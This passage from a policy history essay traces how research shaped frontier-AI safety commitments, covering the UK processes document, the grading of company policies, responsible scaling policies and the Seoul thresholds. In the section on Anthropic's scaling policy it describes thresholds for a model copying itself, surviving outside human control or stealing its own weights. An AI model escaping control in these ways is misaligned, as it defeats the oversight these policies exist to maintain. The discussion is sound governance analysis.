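Other passages probably have different origins. The government suggested having a model write several answers and showing the user only the least harmful one, which Anthropic had tested in its 2022 red-teaming study. It also mentioned a "constitutional" approach, another Anthropic method, in which written principles guide a model's training. The document uses the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", from British workplace safety practice, to describe how much risk to accept. That phrase would be familiar to a British official, though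 GovAI researchers had also studied how other dangerous industries assess risk.

Different proposals can also share a name. The document recommends "Know Your Customer" checks, a term from banking, for people who use a model through a company's interface. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim of GovAI proposed checks with the same name in 2023, but for customers who rent computing power to train their own models. A search for shared terms would count this as a match, although the two schemes involve different companies and address different dangers.

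### Where the term "frontier AI" came from

The most visible shared term is "frontier AI" itself. In the first half of 2023, British officials mostly wrote about "foundation models", as the Taskforce's original name shows. Researchers did too; Mulani and Whittlestone, for example, used the term in the title of the reporting scheme they published through GovAI in June.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote about "what we term 'frontier AI' models". Later that month, the White House commitments used the phrase "current industry frontier", and the Frontier Model Forum was announced. The UK renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The word "frontier" also appeared in the October processes document and in the title of the Seoul commitments the next year.

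The order of events seems to favour Anderljung and colleagues as the source of the term. Divya Siddarth, a founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, may have brought it to the Taskforce. She co-wrote the paper, and the Taskforce announced her secondment on the day it changed its name. But AI developers had long described the best available systems as the frontier, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also co-wrote the paper. The companies could have spread the term through their own contacts with both governments.

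Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI by its danger, as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The Frontier Model Forum defined it by comparison with other models. It limited membership to developers whose models go beyond what the best existing ones can do and "can perform a wide variety of tasks".

The British definition repeats the quoted phrase exactly and closely follows the wording of the comparison with existing models. The drafters therefore almost certainly adapted the companies' definition, or an earlier text behind it, and broadened it to include models that only match the best. They cited the paper by Anderljung and colleagues but did not use its definition.

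Under the paper's definition, someone has to judge whether a model could be dangerous before deciding whether it counts as frontier AI. The British definition includes the best models whether or not anyone has shown that they are dangerous, and may exclude a weaker model with one very dangerous skill. Research probably helped make the term fashionable in policy circles, but the British government seems to have taken its definition from the companies.

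### What the companies published

In September 2023, Donelan asked the leading AI companies for their safety policies. The UK government set out nine areas for them to cover, matching the nine processes in its document. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies on 27 October. Inflection joined later, and its policy is now on the government's list with the other six.

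By 31 October, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had graded the first six companies' policies. The group of 15 included specialists in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and language model security. They divided the government's document into 42 practices and gave each company two points for each practice its policy clearly met, one if it might have met it and none if it did not. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The group then converted each company's total, out of a maximum of 84 points, to a percentage and a letter grade.

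| Company | Score | Grade | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Published scaling policy | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Internal approval for use of data | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Scaling policy still in preparation |
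| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Research on risks | Protection of weights and monitoring of misuse |

Small differences in these scores mean little, such as the gap of about one point out of 84 between Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of the points Anthropic lost were on questions about training data, which it seems to have read as questions about its users' data. Meta's low score partly reflects its policy of releasing model weights.

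Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues graded the companies quickly and published their spreadsheet so that readers could enter different scores. They assessed what companies had written, so a company lost points for practices it followed but didn't mention, and could gain points for practices it described but didn't follow. They also treated the document as a checklist, although the government had offered it only as a set of options, so a low score didn't mean that a company had broken a promise.

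The graders were independent of the government and the companies, but less independent of the researchers who had helped with the document. The graders thanked Heim and Jonas Schuett of GovAI for comments. Jeffrey Ladish, a co-author, had previously worked on security at Anthropic, which received the highest score. The published spreadsheet and the second check on each score reduce the risk of bias but don't remove it.

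Other reviewers ranked the companies differently. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gives the views of its leader, Nate Soares, and of Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely. Soares wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans and would have given every company an F. Even so, both placed OpenAI well above Google DeepMind, and Gray rated OpenAI about equal to Anthropic. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argued that scoring one answer at a time underrated OpenAI.

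The reviewers disagreed partly because they asked different questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked whether a policy covered the items on the government's list, and they weighted every item equally. Soares asked whether a policy would prevent a catastrophe, and thought the government had left out the most important items. He wanted independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was creating, and a plan for what to do if companies found dangers they could not fix while smaller groups were close behind.

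Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from such policies. One company offered up to $15,000 for reported flaws and another up to $20,000, and he saw no way to tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful assessment would also have to cover companies' records.

The grades still help test whether the government simply wrote down what companies already did. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, so that item could easily have come from them. None met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data, or that of preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people were badly misusing it. Both are among the processes the government had added to the July 2023 commitments, and they more likely came from researchers or officials than from the companies' policies.

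### A narrow network

Critics also drew on the records that help to establish research influence. In September 2023 Politico reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" over Sunak's AI plans. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit The Citizens published two days before the summit, argued that private interests and effective altruism might unduly influence the Taskforce. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many of its supporters give priority to preventing catastrophes from AI.

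The article described several financial and personal ties. Paul Christiano, a founder of ARC and a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, worked at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy is a large funder associated with effective altruism. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair and Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment firm that raised money from two founders of DeepMind. Mila, the research institute led by another board member, Yoshua Bengio, had received several grants from Google.

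DSIT did not respond to Byline Times' questions. In September it had said that Taskforce appointments would follow its normal rules on conflicts of interest, but Byline Times pointed out that the department would not explain how these rules worked in practice. This is a fair criticism, because the public could not tell whether an adviser had to leave discussions about a company he had worked for. But the article shows only that the ties existed and gives no example of a decision they changed.

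The Taskforce was also more varied than the criticism suggests. Three of the advisory board's seven initial members were national security officials, and another, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Chowdhury had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. The contributors to the processes document were even more varied, since the BCS, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Oxford academics were outside the circle Byline Times described.

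The research organisations' funding is a more serious problem for anyone judging their influence. Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder, and in 2024 GovAI expected it to cover most of its costs for the next two years. A senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy sat on GovAI's advisory board. Open Philanthropy had also funded CSET's founding and given RAND $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

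A shared funder can lead organisations to agree without dictating their findings, by supporting people who already hold similar views and will tend to recommend similar things. An official who heard the same advice from GovAI, CSET and RAND might have mistaken it for a broad consensus.

More than 100 organisations and individuals made a different complaint in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). In the text quoted by UNI Global Union, an international union federation, the signatories called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on speculation about remote "existential risks" from "frontier" systems (the quotation marks are theirs). They also called civil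 society's involvement "selective and limited", as quoted in the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*.

Hogarth had already defended the focus in the government's press release, saying the summit would concentrate on frontier AI "very deliberately as these are the models which are most capable" and that more capable systems could bring more risk. This explains why the government wanted to discuss such models, but not why it gave unions and affected workers so little part. It also leaves out existing harms from simple systems, which employers can use to decide whom to hire or dismiss. Computer Weekly reported the letter's complaint that the government had excluded the workers most affected by AI.

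The complaint about remote risks applies less to the processes document than to the summit, because the document covers present-day problems. Its processes for companies include checking training data for bias, private information and child sexual abuse material, and assessing whether their safeguards restrict legitimate discussion of sensitive topics. But its definition of frontier AI excludes most of the simpler systems that concerned the unions.

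Some organisations evidently contributed to the document and still thought that the government was consulting too few people. The British Safety Council listed the Alan Turing Institute among the letter's signatories, and National Technology News' *AI summit branded 'missed opportunity' by UK civil society orgs* listed the BCS. The government had thanked both for their help with the document, and in its press release a BCS representative had praised the document for moving the industry forwards "significantly".

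By 2025 critics on the American right were attacking the same funder, Open Philanthropy, for nearly the opposite reason. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist who favours light regulation, claimed it had paid for a global propaganda campaign about AI. As evidence, he cited polls in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of one funder. The article also quoted a defence that described the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

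The critics and the funded organisations agree that the network had influence but disagree about whether that was good. *lukeprog's Quick takes*, the forum page of an Open Philanthropy employee, credits dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years" with much of the progress on severe AI risks, including the government safety institutes and the companies' scaling policies. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because both sides had a reason to exaggerate the network's influence. A funder wants its grants to have mattered, and a critic's story about a hidden network is more compelling if the network is powerful.

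## From responsible scaling policies to the Seoul thresholds

The companies' scaling policies have the best-documented history of the achievements that the Open Philanthropy employee credited to this network. Researchers and companies named each other as sources at the time. Within eight months, the idea had spread to the UK processes document and from there to the Seoul commitments.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

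A responsible scaling policy makes further development conditional on safety measures. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the group published while it was still called ARC Evals, explains that such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy, in METR's view, has five components:

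- limits, meaning the observations about a model's abilities that would make it unsafe to go on
- the protections needed to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs
- a response, including readiness to pause, if a model passes the limits before the protections are good enough
- accountability, so that outsiders can check and criticise what the company does

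METR hoped the idea would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expect a catastrophe get a promise to stop if tests find a dangerous ability, and those who consider the worry premature can carry on until then. Both groups have to trust the tests, and METR admitted that it might not be possible to build tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms.

The first such policy, by Anthropic (2023), took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program, for example, is ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.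 A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

Self-copying is the easier ability to trace through the policy because Anthropic attached a number to it. A model reaches ASL-3 if it has a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that Anthropic developed in consultation with Paul Christiano and ARC Evals. Anthropic counted anything the model could do after further training or other improvements that cost less than 1 per cent as much as its original training. Safety training therefore makes little difference to the result, since a thief could probably remove it within that budget.

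A model can also become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so Anthropic designs the test to raise the alarm at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the alarm, but it would at the next test, at 396 units, which is still below 600. This calculation depends on knowing roughly where the danger begins, and Anthropic acknowledged that designing such tests was a new field.

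Anthropic thought that a model just over the ASL-3 line would be unlikely to steal its own weights or survive for long outside the company. It was more worried that somebody else would steal the model. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would therefore make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to take the weights and that even states could not do so without significant expense. It consulted the RAND team whose report on securing weights had not yet been published about these measures. Before Anthropic deployed the model, even to its own staff, experts would also have to try and fail to get its help with catastrophic misuse.

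If a model triggered the alarm before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, update the policy and continue.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would not resume until the protections were in place.
- If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

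A company under pressure to continue has an obvious reason to conclude that the test was too strict. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

### Who influenced whom

METR published its general description on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, but Anthropic had already acknowledged the group's influence. Anthropic wrote in the policy that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In announcing the policy, Anthropic also credited the group with "originating and spearheading" the framework.

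This is better evidence of influence than a research group's own claim, because Anthropic could have kept the credit for itself, though it had some interest in showing that outsiders had helped write its rules. METR attributed much of the content and design to Christiano and thanked Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for help with framing and language.

The link to the British government is also fairly well documented. METR wrote that it had been "consulting with several parties" about these policies, and in a footnote to those words it cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, a Californian state senator's press release and Anthropic's announcement. METR did not state there that it had advised Donelan, but the footnote shows that a British minister was talking about responsible scaling before the UK processes document came out. Christiano was also an adviser to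 the Taskforce, and his Alignment Research Center had contributed to the document.

Some of the wording also suggests that the British drafters were working from Anthropic's policy or from METR's guidance. Anthropic described the risk of "overshooting" a threshold and proposed a buffer to prevent it. Five weeks later the UK government warned companies about "overshooting" and suggested "buffer thresholds". Both texts also recommend planning for a pause in a way that limits disruption to customers, having the board approve the policy and making a named person responsible for it. Any one of these similarities could be a coincidence, but it is less likely that all of them are. Because METR had advised Anthropic, we can't tell from the wording which source the drafters used.

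Companies may also have taken ideas from governments. Anthropic listed "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US among its inspirations. Donelan's request to the companies that September covered the same nine areas as the later document, so officials may have chosen the subject before METR published anything about it. Perhaps they did so after private conversations with METR or Anthropic.

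The companies then promoted and extended the idea themselves. Dario Amodei prepared remarks on Anthropic's policy for the Bletchley summit, which appear in a list of forum posts by elifland (2023), *Responsible Scaling Policies*. In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, under which it would not release a model whose risk it still rated "high" after adding safeguards, and would not develop further a model it still rated "critical". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. DeepMind's framework may have been as much a product of the Seoul negotiations as a source for them, because a company that knows what governments are about to ask for has good reason to publish first.

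The case for research influence is stronger here than for red-teaming, model weights or outside testing, because Anthropic confirmed the first step, its own use of the research, in writing at the time. But by the time governments asked for thresholds, three of the companies had already written their own, and officials could have learned most of what they needed from those.

### What changed on the way to Seoul

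The British government divided responsible capability scaling into seven practices: assessing risks, setting thresholds, committing to protections at each threshold, adapting them to each stage of a model's use, preparing to pause, sharing details with governments and other companies, and establishing accountability. Paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul commitments cover the central part of this list.

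| Subject | METR, September 2023 | UK processes document, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Specific observations about dangerous capabilities | A level of risk, tied to tests on which observers would agree | A level at which severe risk is intolerable |
| Outsiders' role in setting it | Opportunities for third-party critique | Consultation, including with governments | Input from "trusted actors", including governments "as appropriate" |
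| Margin for error | Early warning signs | Lower buffer thresholds | Monitoring how close a model is |
| Protections | Specified for each limit | Specific measures promised in advance | An explanation of how the company will choose and apply them |
| Risk left after protections | Absent | Assessed again | Must stay below the threshold |
| Telling governments | If the company continues despite the danger | When a model reaches a threshold, and again before release | No specific duty in these paragraphs |
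| If protections fall short | Readiness to pause | Preparations to pause | No development or deployment, "in the extreme" |

The Seoul commitments weakened the part about protections most. The British document suggests that a company commit in advance to specific measures for each threshold, but under paragraph III of the Seoul text a company only has to "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented", which it could arguably do by describing a procedure without naming any measures. The Seoul text also dropped the British suggestion that companies tell the government when a model reaches a threshold. It has only a general promise, in paragraph VII, to share sensitive details "as appropriate".

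The Seoul text also allows more kinds of threshold. According to the copy in AGORA, companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. It should be "possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. The British document set a higher standard, under which several observers with the same information would reach the same answer. If only the company can make that judgement, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise.

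The Seoul commitments are stronger on stopping than METR's description or the UK document, because companies moved from preparing to pause to promising not to develop or deploy a model. Anthropic's own policy is a closer precedent, since Anthropic had already committed to pausing whenever its ability to train models outpaced its safety measures. Paragraph II also added a duty for companies to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable risk.

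An exception in the preamble weakens the commitments. It lets companies' approaches to them, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", evolve as the science develops, provided the companies publish their reasons. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company could change even that by issuing a public update.

The Seoul drafters almost certainly worked from the British document, since they defined frontier AI in nearly the same words and the British government was one of the two hosts. The text doesn't show why they changed the other passages. The companies may have resisted the more specific duties, or the governments may have loosened the wording to attract more signatories. When METR first compared company policies in August 2024, it had only three to study, and all three included conditions for halting. For the other thirteen original signatories,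 the promise to halt was probably new. Successive drafts of paragraph III, or a negotiator's account, would show who asked for the weaker wording.

### Risk management as a second source

Some terms in the British and Seoul texts are much older than responsible scaling policies. One is residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its protections. The British document recommends assessing it, and Seoul's paragraph IV makes further development depend on it, but METR's post does not use the term. British safety regulators have also long divided risks into intolerable, tolerable if reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable. Seoul's "intolerable" belongs to that tradition, and the British government described criteria for accepting risk as "standard in many other contexts".

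An official with experience of nuclear or workplace safety could therefore have come up with thresholds, protections and a check on the remaining risk without reading anything by METR. Even the pause has a precedent in ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation, which lists not starting or not continuing an activity among the ways to deal with a risk.

But ordinary risk management doesn't explain the name "responsible capability scaling", the buffer against overshooting, or the use of tests on smaller models to decide whether to train a larger one. These features are specific to AI and closely match the work of METR, Anthropic and Shevlane and colleagues. The British drafters most likely combined the two traditions. Some of the ordinary risk management may also have come from GovAI's work on risk in other industries.

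### The dispute over responsible scaling

Siméon Campos thought the new policies had ignored this older tradition. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compared METR's five components with ISO 31000. He had worked on AI standards for about ten months and considered even the ISO standard weak by the norms of other industries.

Campos's main objection was that the policies contained no probabilities. Anthropic had written, for example, that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the real world or to steal its own weights. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years. Without such a figure, nobody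 can tell after an accident whether the company managed its risks badly or was unlucky.

He also thought that testing for a few known dangers could not replace a systematic search for others. A company might miss how several moderately dangerous abilities could combine, just as nuclear engineers had failed to foresee the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Campos's third complaint was about what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a company could continue past its limits if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, board and government that its work was no longer safe. Campos replied that every company considers itself the responsible one, so all could use the exception. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version, for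 an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

Campos wanted companies to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to state that governments should not adopt them as public policy. He also proposed that an independent panel estimate the annual chance that someone would steal an ASL-3 model or that it would cause a catastrophe. Forecasters and researchers he had asked put the yearly probability of human extinction from such a model at more than 1 per cent, and some as high as 5 per cent. These figures are very weak evidence of the risk, since they came from people around him and he did not explain how they reached them. The lack of a published estimate from Anthropic still mattered, because people who agreed with these figures could hardly call the policy responsible and had no company figure to compare them with.

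In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano accepted much of this. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold but would leave a lot of it, and he found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not "responsible". He considered a global, enforced pause safer still, though politically difficult and costly. He also wanted effective independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy. He defended concrete thresholds as better than vague promises because they put pressure on companies to prepare and give the public something definite to criticise.

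Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, replied to Campos. He agreed that existing policies were insufficient but thought the real disagreement was about how those policies would affect regulation. In his view, turning them into law would make it easier to pass better laws later, because new opportunities to legislate would keep arising as AI became more important to the economy. He had argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that the people calling for a pause lacked a coherent policy, and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive too soon for regulators to correct a weak first attempt.

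Both predictions have come partly true. California and New York turned published safety frameworks into legal duties within about three years, as Hubinger's argument would suggest. But according to the extract in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), California's SB 53 requires companies to describe the thresholds they use. This leaves the choice of thresholds to the companies, which is the weakness Campos feared governments would copy.

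METR changed its position during the dispute. An early version of its post, preserved on a forum as *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward". On 26 October 2023, the day after Campos's article, METR edited the post in response to readers' feedback. In the new version, METR warned that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and said that it had designed the policies for companies rather than policymakers. The British government published its version the next day. This was consistent with METR's hope from the start that the policies would become a testing ground for regulation, but even METR, which originated the idea, described it as a first step.

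Several of the defenders had a stake in the outcome. Christiano had largely designed the policies, and Hubinger's employer had adopted the first one. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had spent much of the previous few months helping to get scaling policies adopted, although he believed the world was not ready for the most powerful AI. These ties don't refute the arguments, and Christiano's concessions make him more credible. But a government that heard about scaling policies from METR, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy in the same autumn was hearing from a small group who had worked on them together.

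### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Campos's demand for numbers raises the question of who should choose them. The British government suggested that companies consult outsiders when setting thresholds, because the harms involved often fall on the rest of society. The Seoul commitments still left the final choice to each company.

In *Responsible Scaling*, written two months before Seoul, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with the British guidance. They also tried to borrow figures from other industries, using a survey of the limits that regulators and industry bodies set on accidents that kill many people. For accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, which was also Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe, the maximum tolerable frequency ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in ten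 billion years. The level regulators considered broadly acceptable was usually a hundred times lower.

They suggested, very tentatively, that Anthropic should place the next level, ASL-4, somewhere in the maximum range, and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. Anthropic had provisionally proposed that a model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. By one estimate, the existing risk of a biological catastrophe was about one in 100 a year, which would put Anthropic's threshold at least a hundred times higher than other industries tolerate. A threshold that depends on existing risk also moves whenever that risk changes, and companies could pick whichever estimate suits them.

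These comparisons help show how high a company's threshold may be, but they can't determine what it should be. The limits Anderson-Samways and colleagues found differ by a factor of a million, and nobody has the decades of data on frontier models that engineers have on dams or reactors. The researchers recognised that their figures were only a starting point and wanted a government body, or failing that an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, to develop standard thresholds.

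Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung reached a similar conclusion in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), published a month after the Seoul summit. They distinguished between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what the model can do, such as how much it can help a novice write malicious software.

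Risk thresholds address what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but it may be unclear why a company chose a particular threshold. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use the answer to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those for day-to-day decisions. They thought regulators were ultimately the most appropriate people to define how much risk is acceptable.

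This would answer part of Campos's criticism, since a company would at least have to state how much risk it was prepared to accept. Measurement would remain a problem, because translating a probability into a test score still depends on expert judgement. The paper appeared after the commitments, so it is weak evidence about where Seoul's thresholds came from. However, its authors worked at GovAI, which had helped with the British document, and they may have shared their ideas earlier.

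By then companies needed such research to carry out what they had promised. They had until February 2025 to publish safety frameworks, and most had never written one. In November 2024, UK AISI and GovAI held a conference where companies and researchers discussed how to write them. After Seoul, researchers could influence what a threshold meant in practice even if they had not persuaded anyone to promise one. This influence may be greater than any effect they had on the wording of the Seoul text, because the text left so much for companies to decide.

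### What became of the promise to stop

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies on the Seoul list had published a policy, and METR checked which of them set conditions for halting the release or development of a model. Nine set them for release and eight for development. Only six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42) set them for both, as the promise in paragraph IV seems to require, and Cohere set them for neither.

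The conditions also differed in strength. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached the company's critical threshold and the risk could not be reduced. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at its highest level, "Critical". Models one level below needed them before release. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Counting policies that contain a halting condition therefore overstates how many companies had firmly committed to stopping.

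The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of the earlier structure with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic had written the first commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

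The change goes much further than the 2023 policy's exception for an extreme emergency, because having a competitor close behind can now be enough to justify continuing. It is much more like the clause that METR proposed and Campos attacked, and it confirms his prediction that competition would weaken the commitments.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. A careful company that stops while careless ones continue loses customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. METR had made the same argument in 2023. But the argument applies to nearly every company in a close race, when a commitment to stop would matter most, so a pledge that binds only a clear leader would rarely take effect.

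Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments contains no exception for competition, so read on its own, it still obliges Anthropic not to develop a model if it cannot keep the risks below the company's own thresholds. The preamble, though, lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic could therefore argue that it had kept to the Seoul commitments while giving up the promise that had made them stronger than any before them.

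## Research proposals that were left out

Anyone who starts with a government text and looks for earlier research that resembles it will find only the proposals that governments adopted. Suppose researchers made fifty proposals and governments adopted ten. A search that started with those ten might find a research source for each but would miss the other forty, so research would look far more influential than it was.

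The missing proposals also help to distinguish between two explanations for what went into the voluntary texts. If the contents depended on what companies would accept, the omissions should mostly be measures that would cost the signatories money or limit their freedom, regardless of how many experts supported them. If officials were following expert opinion, the omissions should be the measures that experts supported least.

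### What 51 experts agreed on

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey of experts, run between 26 April and 8 May 2023, around the time of the White House's first meeting with the AI chief executives. GovAI invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and elsewhere, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, a term that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Respondents could skip 20 of the statements, so some ratings come from fewer than 40 people.

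The average rating was 1.39, and on average about 85 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement. Fifty of the 51 respondents (98 per cent) agreed that companies should:

- assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them
- test models for dangerous capabilities
- commission third-party audits of models
- restrict how people can use powerful models
- commission external red teams

The paper's abstract highlights these five practices, but monitoring deployed models and checking research for possible harms before publishing it reached the same figure.

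Respondents gave the lowest rating to companies notifying one another before they deploy a powerful model (0.4), followed by not deploying a model far more capable than any existing one (0.6) and letting rival companies' researchers examine a model first (0.7). Even so, 42 per cent agreed with the least popular statement and only 13 per cent disagreed. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had raised agreement. A phrase such as "appropriate safety restrictions" is easy to support because it doesn't specify the restrictions.

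The choice of respondents also affected the results. Twenty-five worked at AI companies, 13 in universities and 13 in civil society. The researchers chose whom to invite and acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, Toby Shevlane and Jess Whittlestone, who had all worked on proposals of their own, were also among the 33.

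Company staff gave higher ratings overall (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or universities (1.16), but they gave lower ratings to some measures that would involve a government or interrupt their work. They averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.5 for academics, and 1.4 on pausing the development of a dangerous model, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. The groups were small, and none of these differences on individual statements was statistically significant.

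Schuett and colleagues took some of the survey's statements from what companies already did or planned to do, and others from published proposals and conversations with experts. A match between the survey and a government text may therefore show only that both drew on company practice.

### Seventeen statements beside the three texts

The table takes every third statement from the survey's list, which runs from the highest average rating to the lowest, starting with the first. This avoids choosing statements that suit an argument. The labels follow three rules:

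- Present means that the text calls for substantially the same action.
- Weakened means that the text covers the subject but asks for less, for instance by asking a company only to prepare or disclose something, by adding "as appropriate", or by leaving the action vague.
- Absent means that the text has no specific provision on the subject.

For the UK processes document, "calls for" means the government listed the practice as an option. The labels also do not reflect the scope clause in the White House list, which would weaken almost every entry in that column.

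| What companies should do | Average rating | White House, July 2023 | UK, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | Weakened | Present | Present |
| Restrict the use of powerful models | 1.80 | Absent | Present | Weakened |
| Apply the best safety and alignment techniques | 1.75 | Weakened | Present | Weakened |
| Report accidents and near misses | 1.72 | Weakened | Present | Weakened |
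| Assess risks before training | 1.65 | Absent | Present | Weakened |
| Pause development of dangerous models | 1.61 | Absent | Weakened | Present |
| Pay outsiders who report flaws | 1.50 | Present | Weakened | Weakened |
| Publish internal risk assessments | 1.43 | Weakened | Present | Weakened |
| Build up to military-grade security | 1.40 | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Explain publicly how they make high-stakes decisions | 1.38 | Absent | Present | Present |
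| Commission outside audits of their governance | 1.34 | Absent | Weakened | Weakened |
| Deploy models in stages | 1.33 | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Publish weights only if shown to be safe | 1.25 | Absent | Weakened | Absent |
| Avoid creating hype | 1.18 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.06 | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.90 | Absent | Present | Absent |
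| Avoid sudden jumps in capability | 0.64 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The White House list fully matches only one of the 17 statements and omits 11. The UK government document fully matches ten and omits two. The Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, fully matches three, weakens eight and omits six. Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, the UK document suggests training methods that reduce harmful answers, which a strict reader might not count as "state-of-the-art" alignment.

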